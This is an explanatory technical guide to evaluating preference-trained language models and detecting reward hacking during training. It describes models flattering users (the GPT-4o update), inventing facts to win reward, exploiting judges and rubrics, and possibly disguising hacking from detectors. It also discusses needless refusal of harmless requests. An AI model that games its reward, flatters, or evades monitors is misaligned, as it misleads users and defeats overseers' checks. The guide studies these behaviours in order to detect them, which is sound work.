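| Our customers prefer the new answers | Blind comparison by customers on their own questions | Average length before and after |
| The public prefers our model to its rivals | Public arena | Votes collected after choosing the version |
| This checkpoint is better than the last one | Judge-model benchmark | A judge from another family, and human verdicts on some pairs |
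| The model follows instructions better | IFEval or IFBench | Whether similar constraints were in the training data |
| The answers are more often correct | Known answers, or experts with enough time to check | Separate results for answers that people liked |

The company can claim that people prefer its new assistant, because the 62% win rate measured preference. To claim that the assistant is also more accurate, the company could have staff check 200 answers, 100 from before training and 100 from after, against its order records and returns policy. At five minutes an answer and $15 an hour, this would cost $250.

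## What can get worse while preference scores improve?

Checking answers against order records tests the assistant's accuracy on the company's own questions. Other properties can decline without lowering the win rate, because the win rate is an average over the prompts in the test. Suppose 15 of the company's 300 test pairs require calculating a partial refund, and the new assistant wins only 3 of them. If it wins 183 of the other 285, it still wins 186 overall, or 62%.

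Judges also see only one pair of answers at a time, so they can't tell whether the assistant gives nearly the same answer every time, or whether it sounds just as certain when it is wrong as when it is right.

### Knowledge, reasoning and coding

Preference training can make a model worse at things it could already do, such as maths or programming. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, measure it as

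$$F = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi)$$

where $C$ is a model's average score on tests unrelated to the preference data, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained policy. A positive $F$ is a loss.

The problem goes back to InstructGPT, which people preferred to GPT-3 even though it did worse on some public language tests. Ouyang's team reduced these declines by mixing pretraining text into the PPO updates, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. Another early remedy was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that, of many methods, this gave the best trade-off between preference gains and retained abilities.

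The generative reward models of Lai and colleagues are a recent example. The table shows Qwen3-8B before training and after training with each of two of these reward models. They trained the first reward model only to reach correct verdicts, and the second, larger one to give good reasons as well.

| Test | Before | Verdict-only reward model (8B) | Reward model trained on reasons (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
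| Arena-Hard v2 (chat) | 26.5 | 53.1 | 60.2 |
| WildBench (chat) | 72.8 | 84.3 | 92.6 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 42.9 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.6 | 73.7 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 67.6 | 58.3 | 67.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 60.9 | 58.7 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.8 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 32.0 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| Average | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.7 |

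With the first reward model, the average rises by almost 4 points even though five of the eight scores fall. The 9-point drop on AIME 2025 amounts to about three problems, because the exam has only 30. The direction of the drop is more reliable than its size, since all six reward models in the published comparison lowered the scores on AIME 2025 and GPQA. With the second reward model, the same five scores fall by at most 1.4 points while the chat scores rise further. Chat quality can therefore improve a lot without large drops in the other scores.

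The size of the loss also depends on the starting model and the preference data. Kim and colleagues used DPO to train two models on public comparisons about harmlessness. On average over five tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction following, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 5.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.5.

The team then trained on 5% of the pairs, leaving out those most likely to do damage: pairs where the starting model already strongly favoured one answer, pairs whose answers differed greatly in length, and pairs worded much like the general tests. Llama's loss fell to 0.9 points, but a random 5% of the pairs reduced it to 1.1, so most of the reduction came from training on less data. Careful selection had more effect on how well Llama learned the preferences. The share of held-out pairs in which it gave the preferred answer a higher probability rose by 10.8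 points, compared with 7.0 for the random pairs and 8.7 for the full dataset, though this share doesn't measure the quality of the answers Llama writes.

An average can hide a large loss on one test. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), raising the strength of alignment from 0 to 2 on the paper's scale lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 82.2 to 65.5. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 56.4 to 61.1. The average across all four tests fell by only 3.9 points. The paper calls the decline in reasoning slight, which understates the 16.7-point drop on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 2.3 points on GSM8K and gained slightly on both tests of general knowledge.

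Some training causes no visible loss of capability. In an OpenAI experiment described in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers replaced 5% of the reinforcement learning data with data meant to encourage beneficial traits. The resulting model scored 76.2% on GPQA and 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. A model trained with the same compute on the original data mix scored 71.5% and 23.4%. Both models had been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison measures the effect of the added data but not any loss in either model relative to its starting point.

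Reinforcement learning may even improve access to knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that reasoning models recall structured knowledge better than their base models. But developers train reasoning models largely with rule-checked rewards, so this is weak evidence about learned reward models.

### Variety

In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and their co-workers found that RLHF led to less varied answers than imitation training, but the RLHF models coped better with unfamiliar prompts. They measured variety among several answers to one prompt (per-input diversity) and among answers to different prompts (cross-input diversity). For both, they counted distinct phrases, compared meanings numerically, and used a language model to check whether answers contradicted one another.

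The variety of a model's answers can fall while preference scores improve. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. On story prompts, a judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the average difference in meaning between stories written for the same prompt fell by 63%.

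Another measure, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen completely unrelated ones score 16. Fifteen identical answers and one unrelated one score about 1.3. For the stories, the score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

Measured by distinct phrases and adjusted for length, however, the variety of the reasoning version's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The model was telling more similar stories in more varied wording, so a developer who measured only wording would have reported an improvement.

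Most of Olmo's loss of variety came from imitation training, before reinforcement learning began. In the reasoning version, imitation training removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning, DPO removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning restored 4%. In the ordinary chat version, the three stages removed 38%, 23% and 5%. A developer who compared only the base and finished models could easily blame reinforcement learning for the loss. Olmo's reinforcement learning used rule-checked rewards, so these figures don't show how much variety a model would lose when trained against a reward model.

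Less variety isn't always bad, because some of the lost answers are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on a set of simple programming problems, and 83% remained on IFEval's formatting instructions. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* proposes measuring variety only among answers that are good enough to use. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the result, preference-tuned models retain more variety by that standard.

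Different companies' models may also be giving similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported repetition within single models and sameness across models on open-ended requests. In its best-known example, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, and the answers fell into two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes that example and argues that the original baseline for similarity was too easy to exceed. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found sameness in most of its tests of 23 models in 13 languages, but describes the cause as unclear. These findings are a reason to measure variety, but they are not evidence that reward models reduce it.

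The company wants the same answer every time someone asks about opening hours. Variety would matter if the assistant also suggested gift ideas, or if the company used best-of-16 sampling, because choosing among 16 nearly identical answers gains very little.

### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Researchers can measure confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, or ask the model to state a percentage. The two measures can differ, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

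According to Chaudhari and colleagues, pretrained models often have well-calibrated probabilities, and RLHF may worsen that calibration by shifting probability towards answers that were already likely. The training objective helps explain this, because the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add to 1. Suppose a model answers "yes" with 70% probability to a kind of question for which "yes" is right 70% of the time. If the reward model always scores "yes" 0.2 higher than "no" and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of "yes" rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The trained model then answers "yes" with 95% probability, although "yes" is still right only 70% of the time.

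The usual metric is expected calibration error. Researchers sort $n$ answers into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by the number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Here is an invented case with 1,000 questions and two bins:

| | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
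|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, high confidence | 500 | 90% | 440 (88%) | 2 points |
| Before training, low confidence | 500 | 60% | 300 (60%) | 0 points |
| After training, high confidence | 600 | 95% | 480 (80%) | 15 points |
| After training, low confidence | 400 | 70% | 260 (65%) | 5 points |

The error is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1$ point before training and $0.6 \times 15 + 0.4 \times 5 = 11$ points afterwards. The model answers 740 questions correctly in both cases, so an accuracy test would show no change. People might well prefer the more confident answers.

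A low calibration error is not enough to make confidence useful. If the model gave 74% confidence to every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Small samples also exaggerate the error. With only 100 answers in the "before" bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average error of about 4 points by chance.

### Harmful compliance and needless refusal

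A safety evaluation should measure at least the rate of harmful compliance, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, and the rate of needless refusal, which is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Both are needed because a model can score perfectly on the first by refusing every request, or on the second by refusing none.

Suppose the company tests its assistant on 100 attempts to obtain another customer's address and on 100 legitimate requests that look similar, such as a customer asking which address is on their own order. Before training, the assistant complies with 20 of the harmful requests and refuses 5 of the harmless ones. After training, it complies with 5 and refuses 30. If the company receives 10 harmful requests and 200 similar-looking harmless ones a month, the new assistant would prevent 1.5 disclosures a month but wrongly refuse 50 more customers.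 The company needs both rates to decide whether to accept that trade-off.

The trade-off depends on how much safety data developers use. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* cites evidence that a small amount can make models better at refusing unsafe instructions with little loss of ability. Too much data, or badly chosen data, leads them to refuse safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

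*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety. Two widely used benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, have standardised parts of how models are tested against attacks. But organisations still differ in the attacks they try, the judges they use and the number of attempts they allow, so their attack success rates are hard to compare. For example, if each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Ulurmak and Kurban argue against combining capability, safety behaviour and company disclosures into one safety score, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

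### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's claims or preferences despite evidence against them. Preference training can encourage it because people often like being agreed with. In a common test, the model answers a factual question twice, once when asked neutrally and once when the user asserts a wrong answer. If a model gets 160 of 200 questions right when asked neutrally and switches to the user's wrong answer on 40 of those 160, its sycophancy rate is 25%. The test should also include users who assert the right answer, since a model that contradicts everyone would otherwise look ideal. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that results vary with how researchers construct the task. A factual test doesn't cover flattery or approval of a bad plan.

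In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The first of the company's two published accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's supportive but insincere answers to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

The second and more detailed account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

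Changing the weights on two reward signals could teach a policy to flatter, even though the signals themselves stay the same and each may be useful. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs-up/thumbs-down signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.74. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70.

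Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed datasets. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers had already discussed the risk. It released the update because of the positive user signals.

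The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said it would treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

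The user trial measured preference, and a model that flatters people can do well on that measure. The evidence that the thumbs signal in particular caused the sycophancy is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each change "may have played a part". It published no experiment that removed one change at a time, and no figures for how much sycophancy increased.

### A habit that spread beyond its reward

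OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes another side effect of a reward signal. It reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" became 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward meant to encourage playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

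OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training the words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also found many of these words in the example answers used to train a later model, GPT-5.5. Some of those examples came from earlier models, so a habit learned through reinforcement learning could pass to the next model through imitation. OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so its instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had to tell it to avoid mentioning the creatures.

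Comparing pairs of answers is a poor way to catch a model's overuse of goblins, because one goblin in an answer is harmless and may even be charming. OpenAI's evaluations hadn't shown a sudden drop that pointed to the problem. The company found the pattern by counting words across many answers, after users complained that the model was too familiar and a safety researcher noticed the mentions of creatures.

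| Property | Metric | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reasoning and coding | Change on each test from before to after training | Reporting only the average |
| Variety | Differences in meaning within and across prompts, at each training stage | Counting distinct words, or including wrong answers |
| Calibration | Expected calibration error, reported with accuracy | Using too few answers |
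| Safety | Harmful compliance and needless refusal together | Reporting one rate, or leaving out the number of attempts |
| Sycophancy | Share of correct answers changed to match a user's wrong claim | Relying on user approval |
| Unintended habits | Word and phrase frequencies over many answers | Checking only the setting where the reward applied |

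## How can exploitation of the reward model be detected during training?

OpenAI learned about GPT-4o's flattery and ChatGPT's goblins only after release. Both look like reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward through behaviour that doesn't serve the reward's purpose. A developer who notices reward hacking during training can stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint, but the usual monitoring curves often don't show the problem.

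### A run that looks healthy

Developers typically track mean proxy reward, KL divergence from the starting model and average answer length during a run. A jump in length or KL can reveal a crude exploit such as padding, but subtler exploits can leave all three metrics looking normal.

Suppose the company's reward model gives higher scores to answers with a definite delivery date, but the assistant has no access to shipping data. One customer question in five is about delivery. The assistant makes up a date for 10% of those questions before training and 90% after. Proxy reward climbs steadily, as it would in a good run. Length barely changes, because an answer with a made-up date is about as long as one that admits ignorance. If nothing else changes, the KL on delivery questions is $0.9\log 9 + 0.1\log\frac{1}{9}$, or about 1.76 nats. Averaged over all questions, that is 0.35, far below the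 20 at which the invented curve for reinforcement learning peaked.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that a sycophantic policy can adopt a flattering tone with very little increase in KL. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes a bug in TRL, a widely used training library, that was just as hard to see. It corrupted the updates in some GRPO runs while the loss went down as usual. A contributor found it by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published specification.

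### Scores from outside the run

The most direct check is to score the policy with a measure it isn't trained on. The developer sets aside some prompts before the run and has the policy answer them at regular intervals. People or a judge model then compare its answers with the starting model's. If proxy reward keeps rising while the policy's win rate in these comparisons falls, reward hacking is the likely explanation.

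A second reward model can replace the judge. In 2022, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in two, fitted a reward model to each half, then trained the policy on one model and measured it with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, suspect that this understated the problem, because both reward models shared the same pretraining data. In their own experiments, the policy declined less when evaluated by a large reward model fitted to the same preferences as the training reward than when evaluated by PaLM-2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences.

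Developers can also track whether the two scorers still rank answers in the same order. For $n$ answers to one prompt, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an answer's two ranks. Suppose the proxy ranks five answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho$ is 0.8. If the judge ranks a later batch 4, 2, 5, 1, 3, they add up to 26, and $\rho$ is −0.3.

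On a fixed set of answers, this correlation can't change during the run unless someone retrains one of the scorers, so it is useful only as a baseline. The warning sign is a drop in the correlation on fresh rollouts. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 training steps and found that agreement between reward models fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty.

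Rank correlation does not detect a trick that the policy uses in every answer. If all five answers open with the same compliment, each gains about the same proxy reward and the ranking doesn't change. The correlation can also drop harmlessly when the answers become so similar in quality that noise determines their order. For both reasons, it helps to read the correlation alongside the average scores.

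### Disagreement within a group of reward models

A developer with no outside judge can train several reward models and watch for answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used groups (called ensembles) of five, trained on identical data with different random seeds. With $k$ members and a mean score $\bar r$, the disagreement on an answer is the variance

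$$U(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here are invented scores for two answers to the same question:

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Variance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits an error in one reward model | 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.644 | 1.1 |
| Good | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.004 | 1.4 |

An exploit can get a high mean score from a group of reward models, but the variance between their scores can reveal it, so a developer can monitor for exploitation by plotting the average variance over fresh rollouts. Bradley-Terry training lets each reward model add a different constant to its scores for each prompt, so the scores must first be given a shared zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues did this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

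Coste and colleagues used the disagreement between reward models to lower the reward, either by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean score or by taking the lowest score. As measured by a gold reward model, both methods eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers. Under PPO, they reduced it, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

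Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion using human preference data. Ensembles helped, and helped more when their members had been pretrained separately, but every member gave high scores to several exploits. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which reduced the chance of factual errors.

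Similar reward models extrapolate in similar ways, so their disagreement is informative near the training data, but far from it they can all agree on a wrong score. Prompted language models have the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined verdicts of several evaluators kept gaining reward while its accuracy on school maths problems fell. A rise in disagreement is therefore a good reason to investigate, but low disagreement is only weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the evaluators. Ensembles also need extra memory and computing, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes an estimate that needs less of both.

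### Outliers inside the reward model

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, before scoring it. Exploitative answers may form an unusual group among these representations even when their scores look ordinary. *InfoRM* (2024) trains a reward model to compress the representation so that it keeps mostly what matters for preference. Its detection metric, the Cluster Separation Index, groups the policy's answers into clusters and measures how far they deviate from normal. A sudden jump in the index is a warning sign of exploitation.

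A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), compared several ways of measuring distance and found that only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked answers from ordinary ones:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is an answer's representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of a reference set. The formula measures distance relative to the reference set's spread in each direction. If reference answers have a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 0.1 along another, a shift of 1 counts as 0.5 in the first and as 10 in the second.

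The method needs InfoRM's compressed representation. In a standard reward model, outliers are scattered and don't reliably indicate hacking, so the company couldn't apply the index to a reward model it had downloaded. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) works with an existing reward model instead. One policy searches for exploits while a second network, the auditor, learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal representation. The auditor trains only on the exploits that the search finds.

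A simpler test is to change one feature of an answer and score it again. If deleting made-up delivery dates from 100 answers lowers the average reward by 0.8, the reward model gives higher scores to answers with such dates. But the developer has to suspect the dates before running the test.

### Three metrics on ten answers

Once a judge can label individual answers as hacking, a developer can count them. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, define three metrics for this, using a larger model as the judge. The hacking rate is the share of the trained policy's answers that the judge labels as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but only among prompts where the trained policy's answer earns more proxy reward than the starting model's. The reward-oracle gap is the average change in the judge's quality score, on a scale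 from 0 to 10:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_i^{\text{trained}} - s_i^{\text{start}}\big)$$

Despite its name, the gap doesn't include the reward at all. A negative value means that answers got worse.

| Prompt | Proxy reward, before and after | Judge's score, before and after | Hacking after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.9 | 7, 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.8 | 6, 7 | No |
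| 3 | 0.3, 0.9 | 6, 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.7 | 5, 7 | No |
| 5 | 0.7, 0.6 | 7, 7 | No |
| 6 | 0.5, 1.0 | 8, 5 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.6, 0.5 | 6, 5 | No |
| 8 | 0.4, 0.8 | 5, 4 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.8, 0.8 | 8, 8 | No |
| 10 | 0.7, 0.7 | 4, 4 | Yes |

In this invented sample, mean proxy reward rises from 0.55 to 0.77. Five of the ten answers (50%) show reward hacking. Reward rose on six prompts (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8), and four of those six answers show hacking, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 67%. The judge's scores fall by 8 points in total, giving a gap of −0.8.

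A newly rewarded failure rate above the hacking rate shows that gains in reward are concentrated on hacking answers. Yao and colleagues interpret it as proof that training creates failures, but the starting model's answer to prompt 1 might have been hacking too, and the metric would be the same. Having the judge also label the starting model's answers would show whether training created the failures.

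The experiments trained models to answer or refuse questions about images, using rewards from automatic rules rather than rewards learned from preferences. One rule scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. With that reward, a 2-billion-parameter model had a hacking rate of 42.6% and a gap of −0.98. A 32-billion-parameter model had a hacking rate of only 18.3%, yet 54.9% of its answers were worse than the starting model's. A low hacking rate therefore doesn't rule out a widespread decline in answer quality. All of these numbers depend on one judge's definition of hacking.

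### Rubrics and the judges who apply them

Some developers now replace the single preference score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. For example, a rubric for a refund question might require the deadline, the return address and an apology. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics make exploitation easier to locate because a developer can see which criteria the answer got credit for.

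Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge had started crediting since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that three stronger judges from different companies all rejected. If the training judge credits 40 new criteria of equal weight and all three judges reject 16 of them, the rate is 40%.

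With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, which suggests that the weak judge was the main cause of the rise, although part of it could have occurred because genuine improvements run out as training goes on. Typical errors were crediting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or only touched on the right topic. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising.

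The team also found a signal that needs no judge. It had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable the policy found those same answers without it:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big]$$

with log-probabilities averaged per token. As the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. In all four runs it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three judges' reward.

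This signal can't reveal a bad rubric, and neither can a good judge that applies one. Even after training with the stronger judge, judges outside the training loop preferred the trained policy if they had the rubric, while those without it preferred the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that judges without the rubric preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

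*Checking the Checkers* also describes policies trained against judges that reason before scoring. The policies' answers fooled the experiment's gold judge too, and reached an 89.6% win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard's second version. Adding a stronger outside judge therefore doesn't guarantee that exploitation will be detected.

### Finding the step where hacking begins

To test a detector, researchers need training runs in which they know when the hacking started. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created such runs by planting a bias in the reward. A clean judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer showed a chosen habit, such as praising itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight set-ups, and it learned the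 habit in six.

They defined onset as the first step at which two measurements, each smoothed over five steps, had both passed their thresholds. The measurements were the average gap between the total reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that showed the habit. One pair of thresholds, for example, was a gap of 0.10 (one answer in five receiving the bonus) and a share of 20%. Since any threshold is arbitrary, the team tried 12 pairs and took the most common result as the onset and the full spread as its range.

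| Task | Rewarded habit | Onset step | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Medical | Blessings and warm closings | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |

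The odds ratio compares how often a habit appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. Within each task, the policy was quicker to exploit habits that were already more common in good answers. This is worrying because these habits also look the most harmless to a reader.

Wang and colleagues then removed the clean scores and bonuses from the training logs and gave the logs to several detectors. Their own detector is an agent, a language model that can open any checkpoint, run calculations and test hypotheses. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor that read three answers, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

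| Detector | Runs flagged | Average error in flagged runs |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 6 of 6 | 20 steps |
| Specialised agent (Qwen3.5-397B) | 6 of 6 | 28 steps |
| Claude Code (four different models) | 6 of 6 | 33–70 steps |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 72 steps |
| Fixed monitor that also saw the reward | 3 of 6 | 100 steps |

The fixed monitors missed the exploitation in all three medical runs. They judged each checkpoint separately, so they did not detect that every answer had come to end with a warm closing line, which is unremarkable in a single answer.

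The agents worked on finished logs and could compare early answers with late ones, an advantage that a developer doesn't have in the middle of a run. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agents would raise false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias, while a real judge has many that overlap.

Arena-Hard, which uses its own judge model, would have been a poor way to detect the exploitation here. The policy that learned to praise itself on the instruction task scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for a policy trained without the bonus. On IFBench, where a program checks the answers, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 and the other scored 33.3.

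A training step that was safe in one run may not be safe in the next. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that the onset of hacking varied substantially between repeated runs of the same recipe, and that the initial rate of hacking didn't determine it. Their experiments used coding tasks, not learned rewards. They use a few small runs to simulate when hacking is likely to take over under a new recipe, which lets a developer pick a safer recipe in advance.

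### Can a language model recognise hacking in a single answer?

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined 11 public datasets with 92,761 entries in a common format. They tested six inexpensive language models as detectors on 5,021 transcripts, each with a prompt and one response labelled as hacking or clean. The main metric was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random hacking response a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached 0.962 and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean responses, while GPT-5 Nano reached 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35.3%.

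The four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two sets of long transcripts in which a model used tools than on the other transcripts. The two sets differ from the others in many ways, so tool use may not be the cause. Extra training on labelled examples improved one small detector on five of six unfamiliar datasets but made it much worse on the sixth.

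These are good results for sorting labelled examples, but hacking may be rare early in a run. Suppose a detector flags 90% of hacking answers and 3.5% of clean ones. If 100 answers in 10,000 are hacking, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 347. The trend in the number of flagged answers is more useful than any single flag. In a sample of 300 answers, the detector would flag about 10 if none were hacking and about 36 if a tenth were.

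The benchmark tests for sycophancy, a concern for chat assistants trained on preferences, only in its multiple-choice questions, which this test left out. The detectors also process one response at a time, so they could miss habits like the goblins.

### Training against the alarm

Some methods build the detector into the reward. Coste's team did this with disagreement, and adversarial reward auditing cuts the reward for answers that its auditor flags as suspicious. This can stop the exploits that the detector recognises. But the policy then gains most from exploits that the detector misses, so a lack of flags is no longer independent evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the reward model. Deng and colleagues warn that intervening during training gives models an incentive to disguise their hacking. If the company penalises answers that its detector flags, it should keep another check,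 ideally a sample of human judgements, out of the reward.

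## How is training speed measured?

The invented company's run took 90 seconds a step and produced 167 tokens per second on each of its eight GPUs. Neither number shows how long each part of the step took, and another developer could report the same step as 391 tokens per second per GPU without an arithmetic mistake.

### The stages of a step

Suppose the company's 90 seconds divide up like this:

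| Stage | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The policy writes 400 answers | 64 |
| Scoring | The reward model reads and scores each answer | 6 |
| Probability calculation | The policy and the frozen starting model each work out how probable every token was | 6 |
| Update | The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights | 12 |
| Weight transfer | The new weights go to the generation software | 2 |

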